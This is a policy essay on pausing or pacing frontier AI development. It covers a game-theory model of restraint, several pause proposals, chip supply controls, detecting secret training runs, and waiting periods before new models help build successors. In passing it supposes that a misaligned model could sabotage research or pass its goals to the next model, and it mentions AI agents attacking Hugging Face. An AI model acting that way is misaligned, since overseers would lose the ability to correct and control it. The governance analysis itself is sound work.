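Now suppose each company commits to hold back if and only if the other does, and each can see what the other is doing. B then gets 3 if it holds back and 1 if it scales, because A will do the same. Holding back is now the better choice for both, so the agreement can last even if each company acts only in its own interest. It may still never begin, because two companies that keep scaling while each waits for the other to stop are also keeping their promises, so somebody has to propose a date for both to stop.

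B might also cheat in secret. Let p be the chance that A detects the breach, in which case both scale and B gets 1. If A does not detect it, B gets 4. Cheating is then worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p,

which is no better than the 3 from honest restraint if p is at least one third. That is a fairly low bar, and inspectors who could track AI chips might clear it.

If scaling alone were worth 10 instead of 4 because the winner would dominate the market, p would have to rise to at least 7/9, or about 78%. Late detection also raises the required p. Suppose B gets the benefit of scaling alone for a fraction f of the period before A finds out. Cheating that A detects is then worth 4f + (1 − f) to B, and p has to be at least 1/(3(1 − f)). If detection takes half the period, p must be at least two thirds. If it takes more than two thirds of the period, even certain detection does not deter B.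 A company that uses a secret model to build the next one could gain a great deal before anyone noticed.

The payoffs are open to dispute. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026. If they believe what they say about the danger, scaling alone may be worth less to them than mutual restraint, say 2 instead of 4. Each company would then hold back if it were confident that the other would. The obstacle in that case is a lack of trust, which is why the loss of trust that Mowshowitz describes matters beyond Anthropic.

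The game is also much simpler than the industry. The industry has more than two developers, some more advanced than others, and one that refuses to cooperate can break up an agreement among the rest. Developers also make these decisions repeatedly, which encourages cooperation because a company that cheats once may lose its rivals' cooperation for years. Both companies in the game know the payoffs, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are.

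The most serious omission is the effect on everyone outside the two companies. Suppose each company that scales also does 2 units of harm to the public. If both scale, the companies gain 2 in total and the public loses 4, for a net loss of 2. If only B scales, B gains 4 and the public loses 2, for a net gain of 2. The world is better off when A alone holds back, even though A is worse off. A's restraint would harm the world only if B, scaling alone, did more than 6 units of harm, over three times as much as it does when A also scales.

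The game explains why a company will not stop alone. To conclude that stopping alone would be wrong, one must also argue that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals much less dangerous. Restraint can also hurt third parties. If models mostly benefit their users, two companies that agree to hold back may resemble a cartel.

### Whether a careful leader makes rivals safer

Amodei argues that one company's responsible practices can influence its rivals, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that a leading company also accelerates the whole field.

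Amodei adds in a note that the strategy of spreading good practices also works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that a company has less reason to race for first place if it can spread good practices from second. He also thinks the practices at the "top" are still far from adequate, so spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. Amodei's evidence, his own experience of recruitment, makes it plausible that practices spread when they are cheap and popular with engineers, but a long halt would be expensive and probably unpopular.

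The claim also assumes that rivals are less careful. According to UA.News, OpenAI argued on 30 November that without shared rules, a cautious company would lose out to competitors that disregard the risks. Anthropic had justified its rewrite in much the same way nine months earlier. Each company is one of the other's main competitors, so at least one of them may be wrong to assume that its rival is less careful.

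### How much of a lead there is to spend

A company that is well ahead can delay without losing its lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Yet in November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Presumably it judged that it was far enough ahead to wait.

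By a rough calculation, a complete six-week halt would put a previously level rival about 30% ahead in the length of task its models can complete, and a year's halt would put it ahead by a factor of about ten. This assumes that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The case against stopping alone is therefore much stronger for long halts than for short ones.

Outsiders can't measure the leads between companies with much confidence. If the gap between two companies is no longer than the time they keep new models to themselves, the order of their releases doesn't reliably show which is ahead. The companies see little more of each other's unreleased work than outsiders do. A promise to stop "if we lead" is therefore hard for outsiders to enforce, and a company that wants to keep going can sincerely believe it isn't far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

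An agreement among US companies alone would not bind Chinese developers. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's appendix would release the company from its promises if any competitor, possibly a Chinese one, were close to a highly capable model and careless about safety.

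But Amodei does not conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can. As Mowshowitz summarises him, there are other ways to restrain China, and the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. To restrain China, Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, and he wants the government to keep its export controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China. On this view, the controls give US developers time to be cautious, so the argument from China is an objection only to pauses that would use up the lead. The objection would be stronger if the lead were only a month or two, or if China could get around the controls.

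Another argument is that slowing US developers also slows anyone who copies them. A follower can train on a leader's outputs, steal its weights or learn its methods from former staff. If the leader stops producing better models, the follower runs out of things to copy.

If the leader halts, a follower that relies on copying slows down only after it has caught up. Suppose the follower is nine months behind and the leader halts for a year. The follower can advance at full speed for nine months by copying existing models, then must depend on its own research for the last three. If it can manage a third of the leader's usual pace without help, it ends the year one month ahead, instead of the three months ahead it would be if it didn't need to copy. Dependence on copying would therefore limit the follower's lead, but the leader would still lose its advantage.

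A leading developer's lead over its rivals depends partly on its security. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to make their weights harder to steal. If such measures work, followers fall further behind and the leader has more time to spend on safety. If they fail, each new model the leader trains also advances the rivals it is worried about, which makes the leader partly responsible for the danger they pose.

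## Pauses and moratoriums

If every developer stopped at once, none would lose ground to the others. That is the appeal of a general pause. People usually call a long or open-ended one a moratorium. Whoever designs one has to decide:

- which activities it halts;
- whom it covers;
- what starts it;
- what ends it; and
- how each party can check that the others are complying.

A pause can fail if developers shift their effort to whatever remains legal, so the choice of which activities to pause matters. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

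A government can also define badly who a pause covers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a US order that applies to companies based in the United States, doing business there, or using chips manufactured there. The last category would be small, because factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains.

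Some proposals would start a pause immediately, and others would wait for a trigger. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a dangerous test result at one developer would trigger a pause there, and the other developers would join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a global halt, suggests in its *Summary* that an AI disaster might serve as the trigger, but warns that a catastrophe could come without such a trigger.

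### Five proposals

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter calling on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later that year whose organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might have ended without delaying anything.

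The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI then proposed a detailed version of such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would start below the current frontier. The agreement would also restrict research into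 methods that get more capability from the same computing power, and inspectors would enforce this restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach the banned level, but only two weeks to reach the level that requires approval. The limit would therefore do much more to prevent large secret runs than small ones.

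Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades. They admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and the US lead, that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that inspections could leak secrets.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) would let AI become much more capable before pausing. As Gan (2026) summarises the plan in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Pausing later means people can use better AI in the meantime, but it makes cheating more dangerous. *AI breakout time* applies an idea from the nuclear agreement with Iran, namely how long others have to respond if someone breaks the pause. Because existing models help to build their successors, this time is shorter when the pause begins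 at a higher level of capability.

The newest proposal is a "hardwired" pause. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper in early October 2026 that proposes stopping frontier training for perhaps ten years by changing which chips the world makes.

| Proposal | What it halts | Whom it covers | What starts it | What ends it | How parties check compliance |
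|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | Immediate effect | The passage of at least six months | No mechanism |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Immediate effect | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | No mechanism |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | All countries if possible, led by the US and China | An international agreement | The ability to develop AI without catastrophic risk | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers |
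| AI 2040: Plan A, 2026 | Frontier development beyond the level of top experts | The US and China | The year 2035, under a deal made in 2029 | A restart in 2040 | Declared computing power, chip counts, audited data centres, open research |
| Hardwired pause, October 2026 | Frontier training, and production of chips that can do it | The US and China, preferably with others | An agreement between them | The end of a set term, perhaps ten years | A chip census, monitored factories, chips that are impractical for training |

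Only the October 2025 statement and the MIRI agreement are strictly avoidance-first, because both keep development stopped if nobody ever shows that it is safe. The letter and the hardwired pause set a length of time, after which scaling becomes the default again. Plan A is harder to classify. It sets a restart date, but Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, says the main goal should be to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If the restart depended on that knowledge, Plan A would also be strictly avoidance-first.

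Even the strict proposals are not full avoidance-first rules, because they require proof that a new model would be safe but not that existing models are inadequate.

### How a hardwired pause would work

Running a finished model to answer questions is called inference. Training also requires certain operations that inference does not, and an inference-only chip restricts them. Fithian and Holliday, two of the working paper's authors, described the plan to Nautilus. In outline:

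1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Replacements take time to make, so governments also find and register nearly all the existing chips and verify that nobody is training on them.
2. Factories make inference-only chips instead. Engineers could design these to run only models that have passed safety standards, or build a single approved model into the circuits.
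3. As the new chips become available, governments retire the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.

People could therefore keep using existing AI, but neither they nor the AI could practically use the new chips to train a successor. Fithian and Holliday also describe the plan in an opinion piece with the economist Eichengreen, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. In the English version, published by Mint, they suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for work they declare openly. They also argue that a pause would make chips with a built-in model more attractive to buyers, because at present the model soon goes out of date.

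Such chips already exist on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas with an 8-billion-parameter Meta model permanently etched into it. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips at the same density. The HC1 can also hold small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so etching a model into a chip does not completely fix how it behaves.

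*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium, with one to four years of work remaining. More flexible inference chips would be easier to misuse. People could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training easily, so engineers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at training.

Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the model's many attempts at a task are inference. Someone cheating could run those attempts on flexible inference chips and would then need far fewer training-capable chips to adjust the weights. Chips with a built-in model would be much less useful for this, since they could not run the adjusted model unless the changes fit into add-ons. The hardwired pause is therefore most convincing in its most restrictive form, which is also the hardest to build for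 large models.

### Controlling the supply of chips

The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. As Eichengreen and colleagues point out, only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them. ASML gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, and that just three make the fast memory stacked beside them.

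Chip factories are also easier to monitor than software. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a factory has shut down, and on-site inspections as a way to check what an operating factory produces. A few governments could probably stop most production of chips capable of training AI if they agreed to.

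The record of US export controls is less encouraging. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports in *The H20 Problem* that Huawei stockpiled restricted components before the controls took effect. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, also made more than three million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules. China never accepted those controls, whereas the hardwired pause assumes that China would want to pause if it could verify that the United States had paused too. Even so, a pause announced in advance would give every buyer a reason to stockpile.

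The concentration may not last either. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the narrow supply chain as an asset governments could lose, and recommends allowing chipmaking equipment only into places likely to comply with future inspections. A country might learn to make its own equipment over ten years, so governments would have to keep monitoring new factories throughout.

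### Detecting a secret training run

Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. He and his co-authors argue that anyone who wanted to go significantly beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to keep the world convinced that the chips were doing something else.

Anthropic was less confident in June 2026, writing that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). Both views can be right, because a building that holds 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell what the chips are computing.

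The tools for finding out are unfinished. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, verifying that chips are only doing inference would substantially slow training only if it met at least one of three demanding standards:

- proof that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes; or
- recomputing enough of the chips' outputs to leave less than 0.01% of their capacity for secret messages.

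The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Fithian agrees that the tools need more time, but thinks their task is easier because cheating would have to be done on an enormous scale.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors from the United States and China inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. These inspections could start sooner than any scheme that needs new chips, but they would expose the companies' secrets to a rival state and would not find undeclared laboratories.

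Governments need a good census of existing chips to find undeclared laboratories. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to reveal most of them, since a business that hides $10 million of equipment loses a large tax deduction. That is a good reason to trust a census of private companies' chips, but it doesn't apply to a government hiding its own. He also says that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, which should reassure Americans about Chinese cheating but give China more reason to worry about American cheating.

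Small errors in a chip census could matter. If the world had ten million training-capable chips and the census found 95% of them, half a million would be missing, about five times Fithian's minimum for Astra. The missing chips would become dangerous only if somebody could gather enough of them in one place or connect them, so inspectors would also have to look for unexplained data centres and power use.

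### How long a pause could last

Eichengreen and colleagues claim that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which summarises a study of how governments could find hidden chips, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, and that concealment may raise this threshold.

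Suppose a dangerous run needs 100,000 H100s today and better methods halve that number every year. The requirement would fall to 10,000 in a little over three years. For the pause to last ten years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26% a year. The pause could last longer if the starting requirement is higher. This is plausible because newer chips are more powerful than H100s and a cheat would have to go beyond Astra. If the requirement starts at 500,000 H100s, the pause could last ten years with efficiency gains of up to about 48% a year, but annual halving would still end it in under six years.

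A pause on training should slow this improvement because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. It is unclear by how much, and existing AI models could help find better methods even if they ran only on inference chips. The controls that Eichengreen and colleagues emphasise apply to chips, lithography machines and rare earths, so the MIRI agreement's limits on research would strengthen the hardwired pause. Governments would then have to police ideas as well as equipment.

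Gan models how long a pause would remain in the interest of both a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts at the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes. But each country's computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed after two years would need only 5.74 months to catch up. The less time the leader has to respond, the more both countries must spend on monitoring. In the example, cooperation stops being worth its cost 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

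If the two countries also commit to matching safety research that each can verify, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan stresses that these figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of real national capabilities. They still suggest that a five-year pause like Plan A's would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to stop computing power from growing.

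A hardwired pause, in which factories stopped making training-capable chips and governments retired the old ones, would gradually shrink the computing power available for a breakout. This would remove the main reason for the deadline in Gan's model, though better training methods would still shorten the response time.

### Infeasible and undesirable?

In November 2026, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says developers and governments can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

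The first reason applies to a pause by democracies alone. It would apply to a verified agreement, which would also bind China, only if China could cheat. The second applies to any long pause because of the downsides of delay already described, but the hardwired pause would at least let people keep the AI they have now. The third reason is where he and his critics disagree.

Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The US lead over China is much too short for a slowdown of that length, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

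In another model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a leader that paused immediately would need 35.5 months of safety research to keep the risk below a set ceiling once development resumed, but its lead would allow only 12. The numbers depend on assumptions about how fast safety research works, which is what Lifland and Amodei disagree about.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate something like Plan A or the MIRI agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also treats a compulsory US pause as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power for inference. A pause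 that ends when talks fail is not strictly avoidance-first, since development could resume without proof of safety. But it would test whether China is willing to stop, which Amodei's argument leaves open.

Some critics doubt there is any need to stop. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (June 2026) argues that the disasters people feared in 2023 did not happen and that US unemployment was still only 4.3%. This is fair criticism of anyone who predicted disaster within three years, but it is weak evidence about much more capable models, and it was published before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

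The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* suggests that the world may have lost the power to stop AI but can still govern its use. Governments have shown little interest in a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of his plan. But he adds that more cyberattacks could quickly change what politicians consider reasonable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that very large efforts have often happened once there was enough political will, though it is more pessimistic about international restraint than about domestic regulation.

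If the feasibility of a pause depends on events, it makes sense to prepare before deciding whether to pause. MIRI calls this building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments halt AI development. Anthropic also said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work. People who disagree about whether to pause can therefore agree on much of the preparation. If a pause is infeasible mainly because nobody can verify it, the preparation would also make it more feasible. Opponents of a pause may reasonably suspect that having an off switch would make governments more likely to halt development.

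### Who decides that a pause may end

A pause that ends only on proof of safety needs someone to judge the proof. The signatories of the October 2025 statement did not say who would decide whether a scientific consensus existed. The MIRI agreement gives decision-making power to an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China.

Companies are poor candidates for deciding when a pause should end. *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, by Ramos, argues that companies that profit from their products should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. A developer that expects to win the next race has a reason to declare the danger over too soon. But Eichengreen and colleagues warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists, and such a company might want a hardwired pause to continue after it had served its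 purpose.

The effects of a pause also depend on how many governments must agree to end it. Suppose any member of an agreement can leave and resume development, and each has an independent 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that it is safe to do so. With two members, the chance that at least one wrongly resumes within a year is about 10%. With ten, it is about 40%. Requiring every member to agree before anyone resumes makes a mistaken restart much rarer, but it lets a single government keep safe and useful AI from everyone else. A country that expected to lose the race after a restart might veto it however strong the evidence of safety was.

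The evidence would be hard to get, because nobody could study the systems that the pause forbids. Work in the proposed scientific preserves might supply some of it, but someone would have to decide how close those experiments could come to the dangerous systems. Scientists are the right people to judge whether a method of building superintelligence is reliable, but they have no special authority to say whether the public accepts the remaining risk. The second condition in the October 2025 statement would therefore probably require a decision by legislatures or voters.

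## Waiting periods and limits on the pace of development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading US AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter from their official accounts, as Fist and Khan note, but it committed neither company to anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that progress may soon have to slow, but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

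Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, as a pause would. Unlike a capability threshold, it can slow all frontier development, including work on models that turn out to be harmless. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that, unlike ordinary safety law, pacing could slow developers down without imposing demanding safety requirements, simply to give everyone else time to react. Passing a bill can now take longer than a generation of models. Leicht thinks pacing might even suit people who want rapid progress, because a government that feels overwhelmed could otherwise take control of the industry.

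Supporters of pacing disagree about how much to slow development. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on the blog thezvi, Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. By November, Ball had joined OpenAI and was warning, in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, a practice developers have followed for years. He would still outlaw letting AI develop new models without real human control. These views are compatible, but they would justify only a narrow rule, and other supporters of pacing want much more.

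Leicht mainly complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects that if nobody works this out, politicians will adopt a crude measure, such as shutting down one or two labs. He sorts the possible rules into limits on what goes into AI development, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress a developer may make at a time. He would combine all three in sequence.

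### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that the law bar developers from using frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones until a waiting period ended. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. Häggström quotes the passage in full.

Anthropic will try a shorter waiting period itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to improve the capabilities of future models. It can use the model for safety and security work immediately, and Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation,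 and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

The main benefit of a waiting period is that people can examine a model before it affects its successor. A model with the wrong goals could sabotage research or train the next model to share those goals, and withdrawing it afterward would not be enough. Fourteen days is long enough for a company to repeat its own tests, but not for much outside scrutiny.

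In August, the AI Futures Project proposed, among other things, limiting the capability of the models that companies may use in AI research. Its best guess at a rule was to allow only models that finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". This is a much stricter waiting period than 60 to 90 days, which Lifland calls a good first step while recommending more.

None of these waiting periods is avoidance-first, because they all end without the developer having to justify anything. A drafter could change that by requiring the developer to show, when the wait ends, that older models cannot do its planned research. Amodei's agency could also move the rule in that direction, but scaling remains the default if the agency has to prove that a model is dangerous in order to extend the wait.

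### Limits on computing power

A government could instead limit the computing power that goes into AI research. The AI Futures proposal would do this indirectly, by setting minimum shares for other uses. In its example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including unpublished work on new models. Auditors with extensive access would check the shares, and the government would adjust the minimums as it measured how fast capabilities were growing.

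Limits set as a share of a company's compute would need to be adjusted often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company now spends 60% of its compute on making better models. A 5% limit would cut that amount to one-twelfth. But if the company's total compute tripled every year, 5% of the total would equal the old amount in a little over two years. A limit on the absolute amount of compute would avoid this but be harder to set fairly for companies of different sizes.

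Leicht writes that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but companies could game them fairly easily. A company might, for example, sell computing time to an affiliate that does AI research and count it as customer use, or train on what its customers type. Amodei conceded in his first essay on pacing that such limits may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

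Whether a government should limit compute or impose a waiting period depends partly on why AI is improving so fast. If METR is right that the use of AI in research explains much of Anthropic's recent speed-up, a waiting period addresses the cause. Ball reports that some sceptics, including Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, attribute the speed-up to spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities. If they are right, a waiting period would achieve little and a cap on compute would achieve more. Outsiders can't tell from METR's redacted report which explanation is right. An unsure government could use both measures, but that would slow down more of the work that is harmless.

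The last AI Futures proposal would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government might require companies to stay below a set limit, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. But 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, an alarming amount to permit. AI Futures considers this approach the best in principle but admits that the estimates would be subjective and that a bad or incompetent government could abuse them.

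### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay came out, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman, its president, published a different idea. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as people became more confident in safety methods and as human abilities grew. Their reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

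Altman and Brockman propose a moving ceiling on capability, which limits the pace of development only if somebody controls how fast the ceiling rises. It would be a speed limit if it rose on a schedule. If it rose only when developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards, it would work like a series of capability thresholds, which is closer to what they describe. Their proposal is then nearer to an avoidance-first rule than Amodei's waiting period is, because the ceiling stays where it is until confidence grows.

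The proposal is also much vaguer. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* relays the objection that the proposal does not specify where the first limit lies, who would verify it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The proposal relies on an agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He expects that the need to monitor and align models will limit progress first, and that society will decide later how much smarter than people AI should be.

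Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised the possibility of something closer to a true speed limit, an agreement to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year. Any such limit needs a measure of capability. AI Futures suggests a combined index of benchmarks, with some tests kept private so that companies cannot train for them. OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, can rank one company's models against each other, but it does not show how far a model exceeds people, which is what the new limits concern.

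The New Indian Express compares limiting the pace of AI development with arms control. The American and Soviet governments could agree to cap missiles because satellites could count them, but nobody outside a data centre can see how fast an AI model is improving its successor. This is a strong objection to speed limits that rely on outside observation, but a weaker one to limits enforced by inspectors inside the company. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, but he still prefers pacing to a pause. A waiting period partly avoids the measurement problem because an inspector only has to know when training ended and what the company then used the model for, although somebody would still have to decide which models are capable enough to be covered.

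### How much delay each measure would cause

Lifland has published estimates for Amodei's measures from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The first milestone they cover is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best people at AI research and would fully automate it. The second is AI that outperforms top experts broadly enough to automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
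|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By comparison, Lifland estimated the effect of a single six-week delay to pretraining, such as Anthropic's, at only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because the delay happens once, while a waiting period applies again to each new model.

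The following simplified calculation, which is not Lifland's, shows why a waiting period delays progress by less than its length. The company can continue its research with the old model while it waits. If research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days sets the company back by

w × (1 − 1/g) days.

This holds as long as the wait is shorter than the time needed to develop the next model. If each new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays the company by a little over two days per model, or 14 days after six models. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is seven days per model, or 42 days after six. So a waiting period has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and the most effect when models are improving each other quickly, which is when a delay is most valuable.

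In his extreme-case estimate, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate Anthropic from the point at which it can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing useful happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He calls the offer inadequate even on these assumptions, which he considers optimistic.

Lifland's estimates depend on generous assumptions too. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures are medians of very wide distributions, so the real delays could easily be much shorter or longer. They also come from a single group, which advocates slowing AI down and takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Leicht writes that the strongest form of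 recursive self-improvement remains uncertain. If AI turns out to speed up research only modestly, the waits will cause little delay, but there will also be less need for them.

The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. A short wait after each model delays progress more than a longer, single delay to pretraining, and this would probably hold under quite different assumptions. Extrapolating the ratios in the table to a nine-month wait gives a delay of about seven months to the first milestone and 15 months to the second, but these figures are little better than guesses because they extrapolate so far from only two estimates.

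### A stream of small updates

Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that improves its model a little every week might never train a model that meets either description. If the threshold for a significant improvement were 5%, ten successive updates of 4% each would make a model 48% better without triggering a wait.

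Drafters could close this gap by comparing each update with the last model that completed a waiting period, instead of with the previous update. In the example, the second small update would then trigger the rule. They could also let companies use only versions that are at least 60 days old, whatever the size of the improvement. Researchers would still receive a new version every week, but it would be two months old. This second rule is close to what Lifland's estimates assume, and it avoids disputes over which improvements are significant.

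Continuous training creates a second problem, because the wait starts when training ends. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a company could use an early copy for research before the wait begins. A good rule would cover unfinished models and also account for better tools, which can make an old model much more capable without further training. And if a company already spends two weeks testing each model before its researchers receive it, a 14-day wait would add no delay.

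### Safety work that improves the model

The exemption for safety work is sensible, since the purpose of waiting is partly to make the model safer. But much research improves both safety and capabilities. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also a better research assistant. Software that lets alignment researchers run experiments overnight will run capability experiments just as well. Security work can also overlap with capability research if the staff who look for security holes find bugs that slow down training.

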